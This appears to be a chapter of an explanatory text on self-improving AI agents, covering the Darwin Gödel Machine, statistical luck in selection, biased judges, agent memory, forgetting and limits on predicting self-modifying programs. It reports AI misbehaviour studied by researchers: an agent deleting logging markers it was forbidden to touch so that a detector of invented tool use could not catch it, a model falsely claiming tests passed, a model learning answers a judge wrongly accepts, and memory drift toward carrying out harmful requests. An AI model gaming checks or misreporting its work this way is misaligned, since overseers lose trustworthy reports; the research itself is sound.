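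The third row is relevant to recursion because the improver in that version stays fixed. The complete machine scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, but its run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the reduced version. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra computing. The researchers also did not run a matched comparison of an earlier and a later improver, which Chen and colleagues rarely found. There is therefore good evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine produces better agents, but only suggestive evidence that it produces a better improver.

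### A score is a poor guide to descendants

The machine scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench when it always picked the best-scoring agent. Two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a stricter rule would probably have abandoned that line.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a team at KAUST in Saudi Arabia presented in 2025, is based on the premise that an agent's own score predicts its descendants' scores poorly. It therefore rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its two children solve 40 each, while agent B solves 45 and its two children solve 55 each. A has the higher score, but B's clade has solved 155 of 300 tasks and A's only 130, so the machine would be more likely to choose B.

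According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the team proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real program has to estimate the value from the tests it has run so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the success rate of a newborn agent's clade is zero divided by zero, since neither the agent nor any descendant has attempted a task. Its method therefore scores the code edit itself before running it. A clade's record can show after several generations that a rewrite was fruitful, which is too late to help the program decide whether to accept it.

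### How luck picks a winner

The best score in a large group of candidates is usually partly luck. Suppose that a program tries 20 worthless rewrites on 100 tasks each, and that every version really solves half of such tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The program will thus find a rewrite that seems to solve about 59 percent of tasks, although it is no better than the version it replaces. With 80 worthless rewrites, the best would look about 12 points better than it is.

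The lucky score does more harm if the program uses it as the score to beat. A later rewrite that really solves 55 percent would score below 59 about three times in four. The program would then reject a real improvement and keep a rewrite that only seemed better because of luck.

Luck of this kind can explain a gap in the Polyglot results. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7 percent of the full collection. The first agent, which had not been selected for its score, solved 14.0 percent of the 50 tasks and 14.2 percent of the full collection. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the best agent's drop of about 7 points is unsurprising. On the full collection, it still scored 16.5 points higher than the first agent, which is far too much to attribute to luck.

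The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on held-out problems. In the example above, the winner would solve about 50 of 100 new tasks, and the gain would vanish. The SWE-bench result needs such a check because the language model that proposed improvements was given the benchmark's private tests for the task the parent had failed. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had stored answers. They also tested the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 percent of tasks, about twice the first agent's share. The best Polyglot agent made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

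Held-out problems become less reliable as a test when they are reused. If a program tests 20 winners on the same held-out problems and keeps the best, those problems have become part of the selection and no longer provide an independent check. Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a test set safely, and studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, two well-known sources of machine-learning tests, found less harm from reuse than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues describe REUSE, a method for deciding when a self-improving system may adopt a new version. In their live experiments, it cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7 percent to zero.

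Many researchers skip even the simple check. Chen and colleagues looked at 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 60 percent reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection. Only 22 percent evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop, so in the rest, readers cannot tell a reliable method from one lucky run. The Darwin Gödel Machine does better than most, with three runs on Polyglot that averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although these scores have the same upward bias as the 38 percent.

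Paired tests reduce the effect of luck by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. If the two versions differ by chance on 10 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. It would be about 7 points if each version had its own 100 tasks. But the best of 20 worthless rewrites would still seem better than the old version by about 6 points, so pairing works best with a required margin, as in the two-gate rule.

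Using a margin makes testing expensive. To have at most a 5 percent chance of accepting any of the 20 worthless rewrites, the program must require a lead of about 14 points on 100 unpaired tasks. A rewrite that is really 5 points better would then pass only about 4 percent of the time. With 1,600 tasks, the margin falls to 3.5 points and the same rewrite passes nearly 90 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing each candidate on 1,600 tasks would cost more than $9,000.

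Rollback to an earlier version limits the damage when a bad rewrite passes anyway, though only if later tests can detect what went wrong.

### When the test itself is wrong

More tasks and wider margins do not help when a test rewards the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they used their machine to fix a fault in its language model. After a long series of steps, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To catch this, they had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. A scoring routine then looked for the same markers in the model's ordinary text, which would show that it was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to 2 points.

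One agent scored a perfect 2 after two rewrites by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. Without the markers, the scoring routine could not detect invented results, and the model could still produce them. Another agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool use from the output. A program that simply kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept the one that cheated.

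This resembles H59, the EURISKO heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries. In both cases the program could edit something its evaluation relied on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring routine from the agents, and they found more cheating when they did not hide it. But the markers were still in the agent's own code. Moving the logging out of the agent's reach, as Lenat did with his protected code, would have closed this particular loophole.

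A test can also mislead when nobody tampers with it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selection distortion, which a biased evaluator can cause even if it stays fixed, from evaluator drift, in which the criteria change.

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a fixed, biased evaluator. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the collection, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4 percent of those problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A loop that selects on these tests will favour agents that happen to guess an arbitrary detail a test checks for, or whose model remembers the published fix, even though the old and new versions face the same tests.

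Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers often use a language model as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on verdicts from a judge that did not see the correct answers. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept.

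A control experiment supports this explanation. It used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers, and accuracy rose by 3 points while the judge's pass rate hardly changed. Adding a second judge would help only partly. After training guided by the first judge, a judge from the Llama family accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers, up from 48, and one from the Gemma family accepted 92 percent, up from 76. Testing on held-out problems gives little protection if the grader shares the first judge's faults.

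*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) responds to the limits of a fixed evaluator by letting evaluators evolve with the agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that on Polyglot, a reviewer agent gives an extra signal on each task before the full tests run, and the machine improves the reviewer together with the coder. The objective can change only between periods called epochs. The resulting coders did better than a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on two coding benchmarks. The method also works for writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark cannot score directly.

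Scores are comparable within a fixed epoch, but a rise from 60 to 70 between epochs could come from a better agent or a more lenient reviewer. The convergence argument for the two-gate rule also fails between epochs, because it assumes that every accepted rewrite lowers the same error rate. In coding, tests with known answers can expose a lenient reviewer. Papers have no answer key, so the writer and reviewer could both drift towards text that is persuasive rather than correct. Periodic checks by people outside the loop would help, but they would be slow and expensive.

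### What a task score leaves unmeasured

Even accurate tests can measure too little of the job. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which a system tried to extend a robot's library of skills. The system tried 847 times to propose a change, and 57 changes passed every test and entered the library. Yet the robot failed all 486 attempts at a fridge task and all 256 at a cabinet task. It completed a sink task in 14 of 230 attempts, and in 9 of those 14 an intermediate step had failed.

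Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception. If a robot must find a handle, grip it and pull, its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances at each step, so finding the handle every time instead of half the time achieves nothing if the robot never grips it. The tests of individual skills also had gaps. In round 60, five of six new test cases for grasping ended before the robot reached the grasp. From round 90 to round 102, the fridge and cabinet attempts gave exactly the same results from each starting condition. The loop was stable only in the sense that its results had stopped changing, and it was useless for these two tasks.

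A designer might instead measure how far a program's behaviour has drifted from where it began. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares each new answer with the first in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern, and combines the four differences into a drift index. Revision stops if the index passes 0.44, a threshold set after a trial on 18 tasks. In the main experiment, a language model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. Its scores rose by 18 percent in programming, 17 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in truthfulness, and the average drift index in each area was between 0.32 and 0.35.

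The index was a poor guide to whether answers broke the rules. Answers in the truthfulness tasks violated the constraints 170 times, including 91 cases of fabrication, although their average drift was only 0.35. The programming answers had an average drift of 0.32 and no violations. An index like this measures distance from the first answer, and a small distance can matter a great deal, as when "delete the letters" becomes "do not delete the letters". Sahoo and colleagues also did not run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the experiment cannot show how much drift the safeguards prevented. They report the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

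They offer mathematical bounds on drift as well. Let $\Delta_C$ be the drift after $C$ rounds and $Q_c$ the quality of the answer in round $c$. If drift changes in each round by at most $L$ times the change in quality, then

$$E[\Delta_C] \le \Delta_0 + L\,E\left[\sum_{c=1}^{C} |Q_c - Q_{c-1}|\right].$$

This follows directly. Sahoo and colleagues then conclude that if quality stays level on average, drift grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This is wrong because rises and falls in quality cancel out in the net change but not in the sum of absolute changes. If quality changes randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01 per round, the sum of absolute changes after 100 rounds is about 0.8, while the square-root rule gives about 0.1. When $L$ is 1, the corrected bound allows nearly any drift on an index from 0 to 1.

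A second result has the drift settle at

$$\frac{L\mu}{1 - L},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gain in quality per round and $L$ is below 1. With $L = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the limit is 0.1. But this relies on a further assumption, that each round shrinks the existing drift to $L$ times its size before adding more. Nothing in the first bound implies that old drift fades. In a program whose rewrites last, it may well accumulate, so a designer would have to build in something that pulls the program back.

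### Safe when tested, unsafe later

A program can pass a complete set of safety tests and still become unsafe when the world changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested this with small programs that had to check permissions before acting. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them more efficient. The models stayed the same, so the experiment only covers rewriting by a fixed improver.

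One typical rewrite stored the result of each permission check and checked again only when the version of the user's access token (a digital pass) changed. This saved money and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the token. The rewritten program kept using permissions after they had been withdrawn, while the original program remained correct because it checked every time.

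In 48 runs, the researchers combined their tests with existing search software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. After the change, 22 of the runs kept selecting an unsafe program up to round 100, even though each of their archives already contained a correct one. This happened because the selection relied on scores from before the change. GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting in all 22 runs.

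When the researchers reran the tests and updated the stored scores, all 48 runs selected programs that were correct on the original test suite. However, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways. Updating the scores removed outdated evidence but could not reveal faults that the tests did not cover.

It also matters which program gets the new check. In another set of 72 runs, checking only the parents of future rewrites left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Checking the program that was going to run left none on the original suite, even when the parent was unsafe.

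Detecting a failure does not end it, either. Under a common rule, a program stays in use until a replacement passes the tests. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two repairs for each program. Both repairs failed in 6 cases with GPT and 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the rule left the faulty program running, while going back to the original program restored safety.

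In the main series of runs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that either full testing or rollback to a stored version that passed the current tests produced fully correct programs that still saved more than 43 percent of the resources needed to run them, not counting those used for testing. The tasks were small and had precise rules about what each program was allowed to do, and few real jobs have such complete rules. In one further experiment, a change in the rules made every stored version wrong, including the original, and the only safe choice was to stop the program until a new version passed.

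## What goes wrong when an agent learns from its own stored experience?

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of an agent before building on it. Many agents change themselves in a smaller way, usually without such a test, by writing a note after each task and rereading it when a similar task comes up. The language model's weights stay frozen, so the notes hold everything the agent has learned.

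### The memory cycle

Suppose an owner asks a mail agent whether the dentist has sent a bill. The agent looks through its notes, puts the most relevant ones into its prompt, searches the mail and answers. The scaffold records what the agent did and whether the owner was satisfied. A language model, often the same one the agent runs on, then draws a lesson from this record, such as "the dentist's bills come from an accounting firm". The agent stores the lesson and retrieves it the next time the owner asks about a bill.

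Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CHIME*, write one turn of this cycle as

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, \tau_t, s_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory before task $x_t$, $\tau_t$ is the series of actions the agent took, $s_t$ is the outcome and $U$ is the update rule. The agent chose the actions $\tau_t$ partly because of what was in $M_t$, so its memory influences the very evidence that will later revise it.

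### How a wrong lesson confirms itself

Suppose the owner's mail program moves letters to an archive after a month, and the agent has only ever searched the inbox.

1. The owner asks about the dentist's bill. The agent finds nothing in the inbox and answers that there is no bill. This happens to be true, so it stores the lesson "if a bill is not in the inbox, it does not exist".
2. The owner asks about the plumber's bill, which is in the archive. The agent retrieves the lesson, searches the inbox and again answers that there is no bill. The owner believes it, and the scaffold records a success.
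3. The owner asks about the electricity bill, which is also in the archive. Because of its good record, the lesson now ranks above an older note about searching the archive. The agent follows it, misses the bill and records another success.

The agent could discover the error by opening the archive, but it has learned not to. More rounds of the same kind strengthen that lesson until outside evidence, such as an angry letter from the plumber, contradicts it.

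*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working test websites. One task asked which software projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. There were none, so the reference answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer and advised answering "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers named projects. It answered "N/A" each time and failed all 24 attempts.

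In a later version of the system, the stored lesson told the agent to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and all 24 attempts succeeded. By then the researchers had hidden the reference answer from the lesson writer and stopped the system from treating lucky successes as examples to follow, so the case does not show which change helped. The benchmark marked the earlier wrong answers as wrong, but an owner who trusted the agent would not have.

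Lucky successes are fairly common. Of the 7,937 recorded attempts that WebArena's graders accepted, a language model that Song and colleagues used as a judge flagged 412 as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent had given no final answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94 percent of a sample of accepted attempts. When the researchers replaced its verdicts and explanations with plain pass or fail labels, the agent's success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website. But on WebArena the judge is given the correct answer, which a mail agent's judge would not have. The judge is also the same model that did the task, so it may miss its own mistakes.

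### A good plan, badly carried out

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from an accurately recorded outcome, because the outcome depends on both the plan and how well the agent carries it out. Suppose that 80 percent of an agent's plans are good, that it carries out 60 percent of its good and bad plans alike correctly, and that it succeeds only when it carries out a good plan correctly. It then fails 52 percent of the time, and the plan was good in 62 percent of those failures. If the agent records "avoid this plan" after every failure, most of those notes will be wrong.

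CHIME, the system that Ye and colleagues built, keeps separate memories for planning and execution. After each task, the model reviews what happened and credits or blames the plan, the execution, both or neither. It stores a lesson only in the corresponding memory. Each entry has a value between −1 and 1 that affects how readily the agent retrieves it. The value rises when the model credits that part of the work for a success and falls when the model judges the entry misleading. The system deletes an entry if the agent has used it at least three times and its value is below −0.1.

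The review that assigns credit helped modestly. On new tasks from four benchmarks, Qwen3.5-Flash averaged 34.9 percent with the full system, 32.4 percent without the review, and 30.8 percent with neither explicit planning nor memory. Repeated reviews of the same task agreed in 88 to 98 percent of cases, but consistent reviews could still be wrong. When the researchers reran failed tasks with only the new lesson, between 56 and 68 percent of the diagnosed failures disappeared, though some would probably have disappeared in any rerun.

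This would not help the mail agent, because deletion works only if the agent receives some signal that an entry is wrong. If the review assigns 90 percent confidence that the lesson about the inbox contributed to the plumber's answer, the lesson's value rises from 0 to 0.9 on its first reuse, which is enough to raise its retrieval score by 20 percent, the most the system allows.

Song and colleagues assign credit by comparing eight attempts at the same task, all made with the same notes. If several attempts follow one plan and only some fail, the plan is probably sound. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2 percent of WebArena tasks with no memory. It solved only 61.3 percent with lessons from single attempts, but 70.1 percent with lessons from comparisons. The two sets of lessons also differed in number and length, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

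Eight attempts take a lot of computation, and Song and colleagues argue that any such method should also do better than just trying again. On four of the websites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3 percent of single attempts but solved 73.6 percent of the tasks at least once in eight tries. Their complete system averaged about 71.8 percent per attempt on the same sites. The last two figures measure different things, since retrying helps only if one can tell which attempt was right. But memory's advantage over retrying is less certain than its advantage over a single attempt.

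### When more notes make an agent worse

In a longer experiment, Song and colleagues used 450 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through them in a fixed order with different memory systems. At intervals the researchers paused learning and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks, to measure retention, and on 50 tasks it had never seen.

Two existing systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, improved the agent's performance at first. As their notes accumulated, performance levelled off and then fell below that of the agent with no memory. This happened on both early and unseen tasks, but sooner on the unseen ones. After 400 tasks, the better of the two solved 62 percent of the early tasks and 60 percent of the unseen ones, while Hippo solved 86 and 82 percent. Hippo had kept 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory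 and 665 for ReasoningBank.

Luck cannot explain a gap of more than 20 points, even with only 50 tasks in each set. But the decline may depend on the mix of tasks. Over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified alone, the same model averaged 82.5 percent with ReasoningBank and 81.5 percent without memory. These averages do not show a collapse, though losses on later tasks may have cancelled out earlier gains.

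Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern on simulated customer-service tasks. Two systems that learned directly from outcomes performed best after three-quarters of the training tasks but had declined by the end. One of them had 3,585 entries at that point, while CHIME had 129 and was still improving.

One likely cause is that new notes crowd out useful old ones. In 363 of the WebArena tasks that Song and colleagues examined, the memory contained a lesson from a task of the same type, but the most similar note was such a lesson in only 60 percent of these cases. A language model found one 75 percent of the time when choosing from the five most similar notes, but only 48 percent of the time when choosing from the entire memory. The other likely cause is that the agent keeps retrieving wrong lessons. The experiments do not separate the two causes. A growing memory also enlarges the agent's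 reachable set, which weakens the theoretical guarantee that it will learn.

Hippo's remedy is to consolidate lessons by comparing each new one with similar ones, discarding duplicates and resolving conflicts by specifying when a lesson applies. For example, after trying to find a shop's best customer, the agent recommended a general report of orders in some reflections, but counting only completed orders in another. Hippo combined these into a note to use the general report only if orders of every status count. On the next such task, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with two of eight without memory.

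After 400 tasks, a version of Hippo that only added notes solved 72 percent of the early tasks and 66 percent of the unseen ones. Consolidation therefore added 14 and 16 percentage points, or 7 and 8 tasks out of 50. The result is promising, but with so few tasks and only one sequence, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Notes that collapse when rewritten

Consolidation can make an agent less accurate if a language model rewrites all the notes at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that did this after every step on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, its notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and its accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without notes.

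This is a single case study, but the danger is general. Even a careful rewriter that has a 99 percent chance of keeping each fact in each rewrite will lose about 45 percent of the original facts after 60 rewrites. One careless summary can also lose nearly everything at once, as happened in this case.

The remedy is to make small edits and leave every other entry word for word as it was. Song and colleagues tested this on WebArena with several versions of an agent, all of which used lessons drawn from comparing attempts. The agent solved 70.1 percent of tasks when it could only add notes and 72.9 percent when it could also delete old ones and add replacements. When the model could also reword and merge existing entries at each update, the agent solved 54.6 percent, almost 10 points less than with no memory. The model could still leave any entry alone, so the freedom to reword was apparently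 enough to do harm.

### Losing old skills

An agent can also lose abilities while its notes stay well organised. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, build up notes on three areas of school mathematics, including probability and number theory. The agents then moved on to geometry, where they could add, revise and remove notes. Their average accuracy in the earlier areas fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent, although the models had not changed.

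To prevent this, the researchers protected notes that, by the agent's own check, had repeatedly led to success, and left the others open to change. Accuracy in the earlier areas then fell only to 83.3 percent. But the loss without protection was only one extra mistake in about 43 problems. The agents also learned from only 30 problems in each area, and every run used the same random seed, so the benefit could easily be partly luck.

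Protection could also make self-confirming errors worse. The mail agent's own check has repeatedly marked its lesson about the inbox as successful, so that lesson would be among the first notes protected. The support for a note should therefore come at least partly from outside the agent.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how an agent can lose old skills when it has room for only 30. When the store is full, the agent deletes the skill it has used least, much as Samuel's checkers program discarded stored positions it no longer used. After a long run of number theory, the agent can therefore delete a geometry method that is still useful. At the end of the sequence, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 percent in algebra, its earliest subject, when skills were merged and protected, compared with 82.6 percent when they were not.

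The difference was largest for agents that rewrote their whole workflow, the instructions and steps they follow on every task. They kept adding checks for difficult customer-service cases until the checks rejected good actions on easy ones. With GPT-5.1, agents that rewrote freely solved 41.8 percent of the easy tasks. Agents whose rewrites had to follow the original workflow's goals and constraints solved 52.8 percent, and they also did better on the difficult tasks.

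### Lessons stored in weights

An agent can also train its lessons into the model's weights, so that it never has to retrieve them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which the model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and trains on this material. Reinforcement learning rewards the material that leads to better answers. The model gets better at writing material for its own later training, which brings SEAL closer to recursive self-improvement than an agent with a fixed way of taking notes.

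After training on a passage alone, the model correctly answered 33.5 percent of questions about it without the passage in view. SEAL raised this to 47 percent. But when the researchers applied SEAL's edits one after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

The reason is that old and new lessons share the same weights. Yu and colleagues give an approximation for the damage done by one small training step:

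$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error on the old tasks, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $-\eta g$ is the weight update for the new task. $H$ measures how sharply the old error curves upwards as the weights move. The formula assumes that the weights started at a local minimum of the old error. A change of 0.1 in a weight with a curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the old error, while the same change in a weight with a curvature of 1 adds only 0.005. Forgetting therefore depends on which weights move as well as how far.

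A standard remedy penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Yu and colleagues tried it on two small models trained on anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry in turn. After all three subjects, the larger model scored 70.3 percent in anatomy with the remedy and 68.9 percent without it. The smaller model scored 30.5 percent with it and 29.4 percent without it. The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The models trained on their own worked answers whenever the final choice was right, so they must also have learned from some lucky guesses.

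Wrong lessons are easier to remove from notes than from a model's weights. A person can read a wrong note and delete it, but a wrong lesson in the weights has no single location, so the surest way to remove it is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

An agent can also lose its constraints without storing a harmful lesson. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from ordinary tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. The share of these requests that the agents carried out, called the attack success rate, rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of safety tests, by between 1.8 and 14 points.

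A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the retrieved notes with extra instructions of the same average length. These are the attack success rates on a set of 100 harmful tasks for web browsers:

| Model | No experience | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
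| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes clearly mattered more than their length. But the control was not quite neutral, because the longer instructions added constraints that may have made the models more careful.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the notes, which record many ways to complete tasks but almost nothing about when to refuse. The rate also rose when the agent retrieved more notes at a time, although each note was harmless. Part of the rise has a less worrying explanation. In tests with household robots, annotators attributed 18 to 39 percent of the newly unsafe responses to formatting. The earlier agent had failed to complete these requests only because its output was malformed, and it learned the right format from the notes.

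In the longest run, an agent based on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps of ordinary WebArena tasks. Its attack success rate rose from about 52 percent to over 55 percent and never returned to its starting level. On the 657 web safety test cases, that means the agent carried out about 20 more harmful requests. This run is weak evidence by itself, because two independent scores on that many cases would differ by nearly 3 points through luck alone, and one unusually low first score would make all the later ones look high. The rise would also hardly affect a decision about using the agent, since it already carried out about half of the harmful requests.

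The 21 combinations are much better evidence that the drift is real. The drift also matters more in a model that starts out fairly safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 harmful tasks out of 100, an increase of nearly a third. In the shorter runs, the rate rose early and then levelled off, so the agents' behaviour stayed bounded even though their constraints weakened.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that accumulated memory can weaken an agent's refusals. It describes a second problem, in which the agent follows rules of thumb that coincided with past success. For example, an agent whose notes link refunds with high customer ratings might start offering refunds that nobody needs. In one experiment, an agent's safety stayed level until it collapsed at round 60, so a few early checks would have missed the problem.

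When Zhao and colleagues stored an agent's refusals of harmful requests in its memory alongside its completed tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. Deleting the whole memory is a more certain remedy, because a frozen model with an empty memory is the original agent again, but this also removes everything useful the agent had learned. Deciding which notes to delete is harder when each is harmless by itself but together they make the agent too ready to act.

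## Can anyone predict what a self-modifying program will do?

Someone who read those agents' notes one at a time would probably not have foreseen that the agents would carry out more harmful requests. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict a program that rewrites itself, and a famous theorem about computers seems to support this. But the conclusion mixes up three claims:

- No general method can predict what every program will do. This is a theorem.
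- Self-modification makes a program harder to predict. This is usually true in practice, but it does not follow from the theorem.
- Nobody can predict what one particular self-modifying program will do. This is often false, and anyone who claims it has to show it for the program in question.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing published the essential argument in 1936, and it shows that no such method exists.

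Suppose somebody has written *Halts*, a program that always gives the right answer. They could then write another program, *Contrary*, which takes the code of any program $p$ and does the following:

1. It uses *Halts* to find out whether $p$ would stop if it received its own code as input.
2. If the answer is yes, *Contrary* goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, *Contrary* stops.

When *Contrary* is given its own code as input, it runs forever if *Halts* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halts* predicts that it will run forever. *Halts* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot always be right.

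Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

For example, an owner might want a tester that tells whether any given mail program will ever delete a letter. Someone could write a mail program that first runs another program $p$, without giving it access to the mail, and then deletes a letter. It deletes the letter only if $p$ stops. A perfect tester would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

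*Contrary* never changes its own code. Both theorems apply fully to such programs, so they cannot be used to show that self-modification makes programs less predictable.

Proofs about many particular programs are still possible. The original mail sorter goes through a finite list of letters and adds up at most three numbers for each, so it must stop. A general tester can also avoid mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Many tools for checking programs work in roughly this way, and as a result they reject some harmless programs.

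Real computers also have limited memory. A machine with $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ states, so a program that receives no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. In principle, one could find out which happens by waiting, but the wait could be impractically long, since even 300 bits allow about $10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

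A given set of axioms cannot settle what some programs will do. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops when it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove this, for the same reason that Löb's theorem limits an agent's trust in its successor. Few people need to run such a program, and we cannot infer from its existence whether a given mail sorter is predictable.

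### A fixed interpreter and a changing table

Rewriting itself does not let a program compute anything that a fixed program could not. Take any self-modifying program and store its instructions in a table $T$, next to its other data $D$. A fixed program, the interpreter, reads the next instruction in the table, carries it out and moves on. When an instruction would rewrite the program, the interpreter changes the table. Each step has the form

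$$(T_{t+1}, D_{t+1}) = F(T_t, D_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $F$ is the interpreter. However much $T$ changes, $F$ stays the same, and it produces the same results as the self-modifying program. It may be slower, because it needs several steps of its own for each instruction in the table. An ordinary processor already works like this, since its circuits stay fixed while the programs in its memory change.

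The line between a program and its data therefore depends partly on how we describe the program. We can call the mail sorter a program that rewrites its own rules, or a fixed program with a changing list of points. The choice doesn't change which folder a letter goes to. If the sorter is hard to predict, that is because so much of its behaviour depends on a list that will be different next month. A fixed program that relied as heavily on its stored data would be just as hard to predict.

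### Twenty rules with ten settings each

A sorter whose table has 20 rules, each with 10 possible settings, has $10^{20}$ possible versions. Testing all of them at one per second would take about 3 trillion years. If the rules never changed, the owner would only have to test the version in use.

Testing a random sample of versions gives limited assurance. If a tester picks 10,000 versions at random and finds no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 of all the versions are faulty, but that could still be 30 quadrillion versions. The sorter also moves towards versions that score well on its own record instead of choosing at random, and some of these score well because of a fault, like the version that deleted junk so that nobody could correct it.

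The near future is much easier to check if each rewrite is small. Suppose the sorter can move only one rule by one setting each night. It then has at most 41 possible versions tomorrow, including the current one, and the owner could test them all. After two nights there are up to 841, and after a week about 41 million. Limiting each step therefore makes nightly testing practical, but a test done today soon covers only a tiny fraction of the versions the sorter might reach.

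A faster way to narrow this down is to run a copy of the sorter on sample mail and see how its rules change. This works well if the sample resembles the mail that will arrive. But nobody has next month's mail yet, and without it even someone who fully understands the code can make only conditional predictions, such as "if forged bank statements arrive, the sorter will start to junk real ones".

### One proof for every version

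A proof can cover every version at once if it uses an invariant, a statement that is true of the first version and that no rewrite can make false. If $I(T)$ means that the statement holds for table $T$, and $U$ is the update rule, one has to prove

$$I(T_0) \quad\text{and}\quad I(T) \Rightarrow I(U(T, x)) \;\text{ for every } T \text{ and } x,$$

where $x$ is whatever the program has recorded since its last rewrite. The statement then holds for the first version, so it holds for the second, so it holds for the third, and so on without end.

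In the sorter with 20 rules, each setting is a number of points, the update rule can only choose among the ten settings, and the fixed part of the program can only move letters between folders. So no version can delete a letter. This short argument covers all $10^{20}$ versions, whatever mail arrives, but it does not establish whether the sorter will put letters in the right folders.

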